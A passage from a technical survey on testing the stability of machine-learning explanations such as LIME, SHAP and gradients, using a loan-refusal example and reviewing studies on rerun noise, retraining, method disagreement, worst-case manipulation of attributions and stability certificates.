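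Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that whether an unstable model's explanations should be stable depends on their purpose. Someone debugging the model needs an exact trace of what it does, including its erratic behaviour, but someone trying to understand the thing being modelled needs to know which influences hold steady across similar cases. For the second purpose, the explanations may have to be more stable than the model.

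In the loan example, a developer should see the gradient because it exposes the switch, but it would mislead applicant A. It suggests that paying off debt lowers the risk, but once the debt score has fallen by 0.01, missed payments determine the risk, which stays at 0.50. The two nearly equal Shapley values give A a better idea of the situation.

Sometimes the better remedy for unstable explanations is a different model. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) proved that the smoother a model is around typical inputs, the more stable explainers such as SHAP are guaranteed to be.

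### Comparing only cases that the model treats alike

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, tried to answer the objection by changing which inputs count as similar. Under their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), two inputs are similar only if they are close together and the model's raw output for the predicted class is nearly the same for both. OSR is the average distance between the explanation of the original input and the explanations of its similar inputs. The distance is not normalized, and a lower OSR means a more robust explanation.

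To find such inputs, Kiourti and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network for each image they tested. This is a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The "real" images were about 1,500 copies of the original. An extra penalty steered the generator towards images with the same predicted class and an output within a set limit. Training took about 46 seconds for a small colour image and three minutes for a chest X-ray.

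They trained a good and a bad classifier on each of three image datasets. On the X-rays, the good classifier was right 94.5% of the time and the bad one 76.5%. They then ranked well-known attribution methods by stability on both classifiers, using OSR and an older measure that compares an input with its neighbours in the training data. OSR gave the same ranking for both classifiers on every dataset, but the older measure's ranking changed with the quality of the classifier. On small colour images, it placed Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, last for the good classifier and fourth for the bad one.

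Kiourti and colleagues take this as evidence that OSR measures the explainer and not the model. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because OSR compares raw attributions, so a method that produces larger ones will tend to rank lower whatever the classifier. Agarwal and colleagues used percentages to avoid this problem.

OSR also answers only part of the objection. An applicant C with A's two scores swapped, 0.50 for debt and 0.51 for missed payments, would have the same risk as A, 0.51. OSR would therefore count A and C as similar, and the gradient would be rated worse for changing between them, even though the model used the debt score for A and the missed-payments score for C. Because a model can produce the same output for different reasons, the tester would have to look inside it to rule out such pairs.

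The output limit is also a difficulty. Kiourti and colleagues deliberately set it high, at 5 units of raw output. In a typical credit model, a drop of 5 units would lower an applicant's probability of default from 94% to about 10%. The rule that the class must stay the same would exclude the most extreme cases, but a lender would still need a far tighter limit.

A lender can apply the useful part of the idea without training a generator. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which evaluates explanations of a model's uncertainty, describes a simpler procedure in which the tester makes 50 changed copies of the input and keeps only those with nearly the same output. For a credit score, the tester could discard every copy whose score moves by more than one percentage point. Counting the discarded copies is also useful, because a large number means that the model itself is unstable.

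### Changes that could really happen

Adding random noise is the easiest way to make changed copies, but it can produce applications that nobody could submit. If a file contains the loan, the income and the ratio between them, changing only the income makes the three inconsistent. Noise can also give a 22-year-old 15 years of employment. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its behaviour on them is partly accidental, and unstable explanations of them don't harm any real applicant.

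Noise that looks small may still affect a model's output a lot. In one of Kiourti and colleagues' examples, random changes of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the classifier mislabel about half the images, and changes of up to 0.06 made it mislabel 85%.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, designed a more realistic method for data in tables. They sort existing records into clusters of about ten and pick the most central record in each. To change an application, they choose the central record of a cluster neighbouring its own and move the application's numbers about 5% of the way towards it. Each categorical value, such as renting or owning, has about a 5% chance of switching to that record's value. They make 100 altered copies and discard any that land in a different class, tuning the settings so that at least 95% are kept on average.

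The copies stay close to combinations that occur in real data. Explanations were more stable under these changes than under random noise, so a test that uses only noise may reject an explainer that would work well on real applicants. But the method doesn't enforce exact rules, so the tester still has to recalculate ratios and round values that should be whole numbers.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest using only real records as neighbours when the features are categories, because a category can't be changed by a small amount. This ensures that every neighbour is a case that can occur. But an unusual applicant may have no close neighbours, and a model is most likely to behave strangely for such applicants.

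### Movement that comes from the explainer alone

LIME and most versions of SHAP use random samples, so their attributions can change even if the application doesn't. A tester who ignores this will blame the changed income for differences that would have appeared anyway. It helps to measure first how much the attributions vary on an unchanged application.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure this variation by running the explainer 50 times on the same input. This gives each feature a spread of values instead of a single number. They then calculate how much the spreads of two features overlap. A separability of 0 means the spreads coincide, and 1 means they don't overlap at all. An explanation is k-stable if every pair among its top k features has a separability above a threshold, which they set at 0.9. k shows how far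 down the ranking the order is reliable.

If the attributions of two features are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, their formula implies that a separability of 0.9 requires averages about 2.7 standard deviations apart. The venture applicant from the lending study had attributions of 0.33 for loan size and 0.12 for renting, which would meet that threshold with a standard deviation of up to nearly 0.08. Venture purpose and income had absolute attributions of 0.07 and 0.06, so they would need a standard deviation below 0.004. A lender could safely rank loan size above renting, but should probably not rank purpose above income.

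Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, the counterfactual method DiCE, and an explainer that gives random numbers, on 50 cases from each of four datasets. With a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in every case for two datasets, and in 74% and 96% of cases for the other two. DiCE did little better than random numbers on one dataset. Repeating the explainer only five times usually gave similar results, so the check takes little computation.

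Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, seem to have found the opposite. When they explained slightly changed inputs from 32 datasets, LIME was generally more stable than Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. On cases that all the models classified correctly, the average change for models with accuracy scores between 90 and 95 was 0.18 with LIME and 1.36 with Kernel SHAP.

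The two studies tested different things in different settings. Conti and colleagues report that SHAP drew enough samples on two of their datasets to give almost identical results every time. Pereira and colleagues allowed it only 200 samples per explanation, on datasets with 93 features on average and up to 1,776, so much of the change they measured may be sampling error. If SHAP is more stable than LIME in one setting, a lender cannot assume the same in another.

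Separability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Conti and colleagues note that an explainer can get a perfect score by producing the same wrong numbers every time, as long as each feature gets a different number. A faithful explainer can get a low score when two features matter about equally, as debt and missed payments do for applicant A.

### Setting the pass mark

Vascotto and colleagues score a case's explanation by its average rank correlation with the explanations of changed copies of the case, and suggest 0.80 as a default pass mark. To set the mark for a particular dataset, they plot how the share of passing cases falls as the mark rises, and choose the mark at the first bend in the curve. They also label a passing case uncertain if the scores of similar cases suggest that it should have failed.

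At a threshold of 0.80, their combined explanation from three methods passed in 62.8% of cases in a dataset on home-equity credit lines, was uncertain in 9.2% and failed in 28.0%. To check the scores, they trained three networks of similar accuracy and measured how often the networks disagreed about the class. In the credit data, the networks disagreed on 44% of the cases with scores below 0.80 and 18% of those above it, so a low score indicated cases that were hard to judge. In a dataset on types of bean, the two rates were almost equal.

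The bend in the curve is a poor basis for a requirement because it reflects how the explainer performs, and the explainer may perform badly. On a mushroom dataset that the networks classified perfectly, no explanation passed a threshold of 0.80. Vascotto and colleagues attribute this to using the same threshold for every dataset, and they set a lower one for mushrooms.

A better test starts from what the applicant will read and requires the same top reasons whenever the score barely changes. The order of those reasons should matter only when their attributions differ by more than the explainer's random variation. Under this rule, the letters to A and B would no longer contradict each other, because both would name debt and missed payments without ranking them.

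A stability score should cover the worst cases as well as the average. Pereira and colleagues tested feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records how the output changes. In one group of models and cases, the average change in the method's explanations never exceeded 0.9, but the largest single change reached 72.6.

The number of applications tested limits what a pass can prove. If none of 50 randomly chosen applications fails, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 applications with no failures.

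## Testing whether explanations survive reruns, retraining and a change of method

The explanation for a loan application can change even if the application doesn't. The explainer may draw a different random sample, the lender may retrain the model, or an engineer may switch to another explainer. A tester can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

### Rerunning the explainer

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that confidently refuses a loan to an applicant, Alice. One run of SHAP ranked the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three factors. Another run on the same model and application ranked her savings, checking account and credit history highest.

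LIME's explanations vary because it fits its formula to a new random set of altered copies on every run, unless someone fixes the random seed (*Green LIME*, 2025). Estimated Shapley values vary because the software averages over only a sample of the possible orders, and because it fills in the features not yet revealed with values from a sample of other applications, known as the background data.

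In the earlier invented example, the loan size adds 28 or 24 points depending on the order, so an estimate from one random order is always 2 points off the Shapley value of 26. The average of 100 random orders has a typical error of 0.2 points. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

Putting features in the right order can take far more samples than estimating their values roughly. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, estimate how many samples each of two features needs:

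$$n=\left(\frac{z}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

The two φ̂ values are the estimated attributions, each σ is the standard deviation of a single sampled contribution, and z is 1.96 for a 5% error rate. Suppose σ is 0.3 for every feature of the venture applicant. Ranking loan size (0.33) above renting (0.12) takes about 16 samples. Ranking venture purpose (0.07 in absolute value) above income (0.06) takes about 6,900 because the gap is 21 times smaller and the formula squares the gap.

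Goldwasser and Hooker also built a test of whether an existing ranking is reliable. On neural networks trained on the German credit data, with a 5% error rate, it could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the applicants. They warn against repeating an ordinary significance test until it passes, since each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Their algorithms correct for this, and one of them saves time by adding samples only for features whose rank is in doubt.

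A lender whose model consists only of decision trees can avoid sampling feature orders by using TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP that calculates Shapley values exactly for a given set of background data.

### Scoring the overlap

Suppose the first run lists loan size, renting and venture purpose, and the second lists loan size, renting and income. The runs share two of four distinct features, so their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features, is 0.5. Feature agreement divides by the length of the list instead, which gives 0.67. Both measures ignore order. Average overlap accounts for order by averaging the shared fraction over the top one, top two and top three features.

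| Second run's top three | Jaccard | Feature agreement | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan size, renting, income | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Renting, loan size, venture purpose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Income, venture purpose, loan size | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Jaccard is a reasonable choice if the refusal letter lists reasons without ranking them, and average overlap is reasonable if it ranks them. With more than two runs, the tester can average the score over all pairs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages rank correlation this way to score repeated LIME explanations of document images. Five runs give ten pairs, which is usually enough for a first check. However, Conti and colleagues found that five runs exaggerated the separation between features on one dataset.

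Alice's case is unusual. Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per case, each time with 100 background rows. For the same type of network on the same German credit data, the leading feature stayed first in about 96% of runs, but on a larger credit dataset it did so in only 70%. Straight-line distance between the attributions barely reflected this variation, just as it did not reflect the reversed order for applicants A and B. Explanations could also be unstable when the prediction was confident.

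One remedy is to use more background data. Hwang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yuan and colleagues in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 rows to 1,000. Another remedy is to replace the background with a summary made by K-means, which groups similar rows and uses the centre of each group. With this summary, the runs agreed much better with each other but often disagreed with an explanation based on all the training data. For a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three features differed substantially from that reference explanation in 89% of comparisons with K-means, compared with 6% with random rows.

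Fixing the random seed has a similar drawback, because it can make the output repeatable but not more accurate. A lender could try several seeds and keep the one that gives the most convenient reasons. Averaging several runs does reduce the error. Hwang and colleagues took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 applications on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each, so five runs would take less than a minute per applicant.

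Rerun noise can also hide a real effect. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how explanations change when a model receives age in broad bands instead of exact years. LIME's attributions varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between reruns as SHAP's did, and the banding often changed LIME's attributions less than a rerun did. LIME therefore looked robust to the banding, but according to the paper, its noise may have masked the effect.

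### Retraining the model

Lenders retrain their models as new repayment records come in. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) tests how much such changes in training data affect explanations. The researchers split each dataset at random 100 times, trained models on 70% of the rows each time, and compared the lists of the most important features. They covered 14 ways of ranking features, including linear model coefficients, tree model importance scores, and Shapley values. All the rankings were global, meaning they described a whole dataset rather than one case.

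The rankings were often unstable. On one DNA dataset, one method scored above 0.9 for average overlap while all the others scored below 0.3. No method was the most stable on every dataset, and simple models were not reliably more stable than complex ones. Different methods gave different rankings on the same data, though linear and tree-based models agreed with each other best. Methods that group similar records without knowing any outcomes gave more stable results than the feature rankings, but methods that compress many features into a few did not give reliably stable results.

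Gan and colleagues conclude that explanations are notably less stable than predictions, but the comparison is loose because they scored the two differently. With two classes, their stability score for predictions cannot fall below 0.5, even if every prediction is random, while their score for explanations, the overlap between two lists of features, can fall to zero.

They also found no general link between accuracy and stability. Within each dataset, they plotted the accuracy of the methods against the stability of their rankings, and the slope was significant for only two datasets. In one of these, the neural-network methods had simply done badly on both measures. Across datasets, no method showed a significant link after correction for multiple tests. But most methods were about equally accurate on any one dataset, so a link within a dataset would have been hard to detect. The result is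 a good reason not to accept accuracy as a substitute for a stability test, but it doesn't prove that the two are unrelated.

None of the datasets was about lending, and a global ranking can be stable even when the reasons for individual applicants are unstable. Hwang and colleagues studied individual cases and found that, on small datasets, retraining the model with a new seed generally changed SHAP's explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. On datasets of about 45,000 rows, rerunning SHAP changed them more. A lender can run the same comparison to decide whether to work on the model or the explainer.

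Retraining can change the reasons without changing the score when two features carry similar information. In the lending study, the loan grade already reflected past defaults, so a model might rely on the grade after one training run and on the default record after another. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applies SHAP to models whose predictions agree and attributes the remaining disagreement between their explanations to the hypothesis class, the family of models from which the developer chose.

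In such cases, each explanation may be faithful to its own model. The applicant is entitled to reasons based on the model that made the decision, so the lender needs to keep a copy of every version it uses. The lender can test for the problem by retraining the model on resampled data, selecting the applicants whose scores barely change, and counting how often their main reasons differ.

### An index for noise, redundant features and updates

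Sengupta and colleagues propose a reliability index that applies one formula to several kinds of ordinary change:

$$\text{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

The drift, Δ, is the average distance between the explanations before and after the change. The index is 1 when there is no drift and 0.5 when the drift is 1. Separate versions cover input noise, redundant features, model updates, shifts in the data and changes over time.

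The redundancy version tests what happens when two features carry the same information, such as annual and monthly income. The tester explains the application with both features, deletes the duplicate's attribution, and compares the result with an explanation of the application after the two are merged. If an explainer gives income −0.06 when it appears once and −0.03 for each copy when it appears twice, the total is unchanged, but the index counts a drift of 0.03 because it deletes the second copy's share instead of adding it to the first. A lender that groups related features in its letters should add the shares before comparing.

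Under the definition, a model update can be either retraining with a new seed or moving between successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The experiments used checkpoints, which may differ from each other less than separately trained models do. On a classifier of small photographs, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 for both noise and updates but 0.81 for redundancy. Sengupta and colleagues identify redundancy as a dominant cause of failure across their tests. Their detailed results should be treated with caution because one reported drift is negative, which is impossible for a distance, and a method they favour has zero drift by construction.

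The index also depends on units when the tester uses straight-line distance. If loan size and renting swap their attributions of 0.33 and 0.12, the drift is 0.30 and the index is 0.77. In percentage points, the same swap gives a drift of 30 and an index of 0.03. A contract that requires "an index of at least 0.75" therefore has to specify the distance and the scale.

### Counterfactual advice after an update

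Retraining can more directly harm an applicant who has acted on a counterfactual explanation. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the applicant needed an income of £45,000. Reaching it may take a year, and by then the retrained model may require £46,000.

Counterfactual explanations are especially vulnerable to retraining because they usually give the smallest sufficient change, which leaves the applicant at the edge of approval. Suppose that the income threshold after retraining is normally distributed, with a mean of £45,000 and a standard deviation of £1,000. An applicant who earns exactly £45,000 then has a 50% chance of approval, and would need to earn about £46,650 for a 95% chance. Safer advice means a higher income target, so the lender should explain the added margin.

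To test its advice, the lender can retrain the model many times on resampled data, make the suggested change to each application, and count how many of the new models approve it. This test does not cover changes in the economy or lending policy. The lender could also promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, which would protect the applicant even if the model changes.

### Features inside a neural network

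Mechanistic interpretability researchers face a similar problem. Many use a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes another network's internal values as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained such autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random seed. In one experiment, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% recurred across seeds.

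The language model stayed the same, so the differences came from the explainer. A feature that appears under only one seed may still describe something real, but it would be wrong to treat one dictionary as the complete list of the model's concepts. The same caution applies to a circuit, a diagram of how internal parts work together to produce a behaviour, if those parts are features from a single dictionary. Before using such a diagram to repair a model, an engineer should check whether the relevant features reappear under other seeds.

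### Changing the method

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down. Almost all thought attribution sizes could not be compared across methods.

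Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on tables, text and images, using enough samples that sampling error should have been small. On a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, perhaps because it has 20 features instead of seven. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked large regions similarly (rank correlation 0.90), but two gradient-based methods had almost no correlation across individual pixels.

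In a separate survey, 14 people said they encountered such disagreements in their work. Twelve of them either relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, or had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two proposed measuring something like faithfulness.

Some of these disagreements arise because the methods measure different things, so both can be correct. Suppose a model's risk score is the missed-payment level plus twice the debt level, and an applicant has 0.1 for debt and 0.9 for missed payments. The gradient is 2 for debt and 1 for missed payments, so debt ranks first. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values are 0.2 for debt and 0.9 for missed payments, so missed payments rank first. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in each input, while the Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to the applicant's score. Krishna and colleagues found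 the same division among their gradient-based methods, which formed two pairs. Methods agreed within each pair but not across pairs.

*GRANITE* (2026) discusses two further causes of disagreement between methods. First, methods differ in how they handle interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the earlier example with loan size and income, the Shapley values are +26 and −8. PredDiff, which measures the effect of removing each feature from the full application, would give +24 and −10 because it assigns the whole interaction to each feature. Second, methods treat correlated features differently. *GRANITE* divides the data into regions where these causes have less influence, so the methods agree better within each region.

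### Is agreement a sign of truth?

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) argues on philosophical grounds for requiring different explanation methods to agree. We usually don't know the correct explanation of a complex model, so we can't check a method's output against it. But if several methods with different weaknesses give the same explanation, it is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them. Scientists use similar reasoning when they confirm a result with different instruments.

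Under Schuster and Boge's criterion, the methods must have the same goal and give different explanations for different models or decisions, since their agreement is uninformative if their explanations never vary. Each method on its own must also give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct ones for distinct cases. Schuster and Boge accept that methods can meet all these conditions and still be wrong, and they treat agreement as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

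Agreement between methods with "the same goal" is too strict as a necessary condition unless that phrase means the same mathematical question. The gradient and the Shapley values in the debt example explain the same decision by the same model, and they disagree although neither is wrong. Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, comparing their baselines and how they treat unknown features, and measuring each method's sampling error against a run with more samples. They count a difference as a real disagreement only if it remains when all these match.

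The value of agreement between methods depends on how independent their errors are. Suppose a model has 17 features, and two methods each pick the wrong one as the main reason 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the 16 wrong features, a reason they agree on is wrong only 0.4% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is wrong 20% of the time, so the second method adds no information.

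Popular explainers are far from independent, which limits what their agreement can show. *XALIGN* (2026), a paper on a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement among TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME as a practical sign of robustness. But TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP both aim to compute Shapley values, so their agreement is mainly a check on the calculation. Kernel SHAP and LIME both query the model about artificial applications, including some that no real person could submit. If the model behaves strangely on those, both explanations can be distorted. *XALIGN* makes a better case for using disagreement as a warning that an analyst should look more closely before acting on a prediction.

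*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers one of the model's training targets, so that developers can control how much the explainers disagree. This may spare users some confusion, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right when developers have trained for it.

### What to record

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions and illustrate it with a credit-risk model.

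| What to record | Entry in the credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| The model and the output explained | Boosted decision trees; probability of default |
| What counts as a feature, and any changes made for display | 14 columns of the credit data |
| The baseline or background data | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| How the method treats an unknown feature | It substitutes values from the background data |
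| The path or sampling strategy | Exact calculation with TreeSHAP |
| Which mathematical guarantees hold | Several, including that the attributions add up to the difference from the baseline |
| Number of samples, seeds and estimated error | No sampling error |
| A sanity check | Attributions change almost completely when the model's parameters are random |
| Scores for faithfulness and stability | An error of 0.012 on a faithfulness test with slight noise |
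| Known weaknesses in this setting | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated, so the method understates their joint effect |

The example omits the stability score that the checklist requires. If an applicant may contest a refusal months later, the lender should also keep the exact model, the application as the model received it, the background rows and the software version.

Even recording the seed may not make an explanation reproducible. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed setting for Kernel SHAP's choice of feature combinations had no effect when the software sampled only some of them. The lender should therefore rerun a few explanations from its records and check that the numbers match.

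## Testing explanations against worst-case changes

Testing an explanation with random changes shows how it behaves under ordinary noise, whereas a worst-case test searches for the small change that alters the explanation most without changing the prediction.

Applicant A from the earlier example has 0.51 for debt and 0.50 for missed payments, and the model's risk score is the larger of the two. If a tester may change each number by up to 0.006, only about 1.4% of random changes put missed payments above debt, which flips the gradient. A tester who tries 50 random changes therefore has an even chance of missing the flip. A search finds it quickly by lowering debt and raising missed payments as far as the limit allows. The risk barely moves, from 0.510 to 0.506, but the gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, compared with an average of 0.02 over all random changes.

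The largest distance is the explanation's maximum sensitivity. In the version that Kiourti and colleagues describe, it is:

$$\mu(x)=\max_{x'}\|e(x)-e(x')\|\quad\text{where}\quad \max_i|x_i-x'_i|\le r\ \text{ and }\ f(x')=f(x)$$

Here e(x) is the list of attributions, f(x) is the predicted class, and r is the radius, the most that any single feature may change. A lower maximum sensitivity means a more robust explanation. Unlike the Lipschitz estimate, maximum sensitivity isn't divided by the distance between the inputs, but it depends heavily on the radius. For applicant A's gradient, it is 0 at any radius below 0.005 and 1.41 at any radius above that, so a limit on maximum sensitivity is useless unless it specifies the radius.

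As in the stability tests, requiring only that the predicted class stay the same is too weak for a lender. The tester should also require the score to stay nearly the same, and should search only among applications someone could really submit.

### What the first searches found

Early work on worst-case tests used images. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. They changed each photograph in up to 300 small steps, chosen to make its attributions less like those of the original. Of the versions that the network still put in the same class, they kept the one whose attributions had changed most.

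Even random changes of 8 units per pixel reduced the average overlap between the 1,000 most important pixels before and after the change to less than 30%. Changes found by search altered the explanations far more, with little effect on the network's confidence. Of the three attribution methods tested, Integrated Gradients was the most robust.

Explanations by example were fragile too. For 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, Ghorbani and colleagues used a method that finds the training images that most influenced a prediction. After a worst-case change, an average of only two of the five most influential images remained in the top five. A lender that explains refusals by pointing to past files should also test its choice of files against such changes.

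These results probably exaggerate the danger for a loan model, because images have far more inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a simple model that applies a curve to a weighted sum of its inputs. Random changes to the inputs mostly cancel out in the sum, but a search can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight so that they all add up. If the weights are equal in size, the change found by search has about √n times the effect of a typical random one, where n is the number of inputs. This factor is 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and about 4 for a loan application with 17 columns. Small images were indeed more robust than large ones in their experiments.

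They also warned that the fragility comes from the network, not the explainer, because the gradient is accurate for both images. Even a network with stable predictions can have fragile explanations, because the changes that most affect the explanation often differ from those that most affect the prediction.

### Why a small step can turn the gradient

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose a target explanation in advance and altered images to produce it. For example, they changed a picture of a dog almost invisibly so that its explanation looked like that of a cat picture. This worked for six explanation methods, each tested on 100 images. The predicted class never changed, and the model's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

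They explained the result with geometry, which can be illustrated with the two-score loan model. On a chart with debt on one axis and missed payments on the other, all the applications with a risk of 0.51 form a line. It is like a contour line on a map, and the gradient always points straight across it. Because the risk is the larger of the two scores, the line has a right-angled corner where both scores are 0.51. Applicant A is 0.01 from the corner on one side, and an applicant with A's two scores swapped is 0.01 from it on the other. The distance between them along the line is only 0.02, but the gradient turns by 90 degrees.

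Dombrowski and colleagues proved a general limit on this turning, for gradients scaled to length 1:

$$\|e(p)-e(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q)$$

Here p and q are two inputs with the same output, d is the distance between them along the contour, and λ<sub>max</sub> is the contour's sharpest curvature between them. The gradient changes slowly along a gently curved contour. At a corner the curvature is infinite, so the limit doesn't restrict how much the gradient can change. The distance along a winding contour can also be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two inputs that look almost identical can have very different explanations.

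Many neural networks are full of such corners because they use units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so its graph has a corner at zero.

### Rounding off the corners

One remedy replaces each ReLU with a smooth curve called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta z})$$

Softplus with a large β follows the ReLU closely, and a small β rounds off the kink. The limit on curvature is proportional to β, so halving β halves the limit on how far the gradient can turn. The engineer replaces the ReLU with softplus only when computing the explanation, so the model's decisions stay the same.

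Another remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Suppose the noise added to each of A's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.1. Debt is then the larger score in 53% of the copies, so A's average gradient is (0.53, 0.47). B, who has 0.49 for debt and 0.50 for missed payments, has an average gradient of (0.47, 0.53).

| Explanation (debt, missed payments) | Applicant A | Applicant B | Distance between explanations divided by 0.02 |
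|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 71 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.27, 0.73 | 33 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 | 3.5 |
| Gradient averaged over noise of 0.1 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 | 4 |

With this much noise, the ratio for the averaged gradient can't exceed 5.6 for any pair, whereas the ratio for the plain gradient has no limit. For applicant A at a radius of 0.01, the averaged gradient's maximum sensitivity is 0.08, compared with 1.41 for the plain gradient. But debt still ranks first for A and missed payments for B, so letters that give only the main reason would contradict each other.

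The 53% figure assumes an unlimited number of noisy copies. With 50 copies, the typical error is 7 percentage points, more than twice debt's lead over an even split. It would take about 850 copies to put debt first for A 95% of the time. Softplus avoids this random error because it needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically takes 10 to 50. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a one-layer network, softplus gives the same answer as averaging over infinitely many noisy copies whose noise is close to normally distributed.

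On the manipulated images, both kinds of smoothing produced explanations close to the originals. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could still manipulate the smoothed explanation, but this was much harder. Smoothing therefore improves robustness but doesn't guarantee it, and too much smoothing makes the explanation less faithful to the model.

A model made of decision trees has no useful gradient to smooth, but the lender can average the output of another explainer, such as SHAP, over noisy copies of the application. This requires a full run of the explainer for each copy.

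### Training the model for steadier explanations

Developers can also change the model itself. Kiourti and colleagues mention methods that add a penalty to the training objective so that the trained model has robust attributions. The penalty raises the training loss when small changes to the input shift the explanations.

Adversarial training does this less directly. The developer trains the model on worst-case versions of its training examples so that its predictions resist small changes. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tested whether this also makes explanations more stable. They trained image classifiers normally, with adversarial training, and with adversarial training plus a layer that blurs the network's early internal values.

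Adversarial training made the explanations more stable under random noise, and a blurring layer made them more stable still, but both reduced accuracy. On small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 80.5% with adversarial training and 80.8% with the blurring layer. On a set of larger photographs, it fell from 96.3% to 70.8% and 66.6% respectively. Few lenders would accept so many more wrong decisions to make their explanations more stable.

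The explanations also got worse on relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the explanation by the change in the model's raw output. Blurring recovered some of the loss, but the explanations were still worse than with ordinary training in all six main comparisons. Part of this may come from the measure, since adversarial training is meant to keep the output from changing, and a smaller change in output makes the ratio larger.

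Bhusal and colleagues then showed the explanations to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with "I trust the model's classification" averaged 2.02 for the normally trained models and 3.14 for those with adversarial training and blurring. The students trusted the second group more even though those models made more mistakes, presumably because their explanations looked cleaner.

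### What a certificate promises

A search that finds no bad change doesn't prove that none exists. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every change within some radius, or a known share of them. Its exact terms matter because several certificates of "stability" don't guarantee that the explanation will stay the same.

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, start with an explanation that simply lists the important features. They call it stable if a model that sees only those features keeps its prediction when someone reveals more. To guarantee this, they replace the model with a smoothed one, which hides features at random many times and averages the results. Each feature stays visible with probability λ. Revealing one more feature can affect only the fraction λ of cases in which it stays visible, so it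 can move the average probability by at most λ. The prediction therefore survives the addition of any r features, as long as:

$$r\le\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the smoothed model's probabilities for the most likely and second most likely classes when it receives only the listed features. If they are 90% for default and 10% for repayment, and λ is 1/4, the formula gives 1.6, so the guarantee covers one extra feature. If λ is above 1/2, the guarantee can't cover even one. Lowering λ extends the guarantee, but the model then receives less of each application and becomes less accurate.

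The guarantee is also conservative. With λ at 1/8, it can cover at most four of the 64 patches into which Xue and colleagues divided each image. When they searched for combinations of patches that changed the prediction, they often found none within a radius of half the image.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, dropped the need for a smoothed model. They add random sets of up to r features and count how often the original model keeps its prediction. The number of sets needed depends only on the permitted error ε and the permitted chance δ of exceeding it:

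$$N\ge\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

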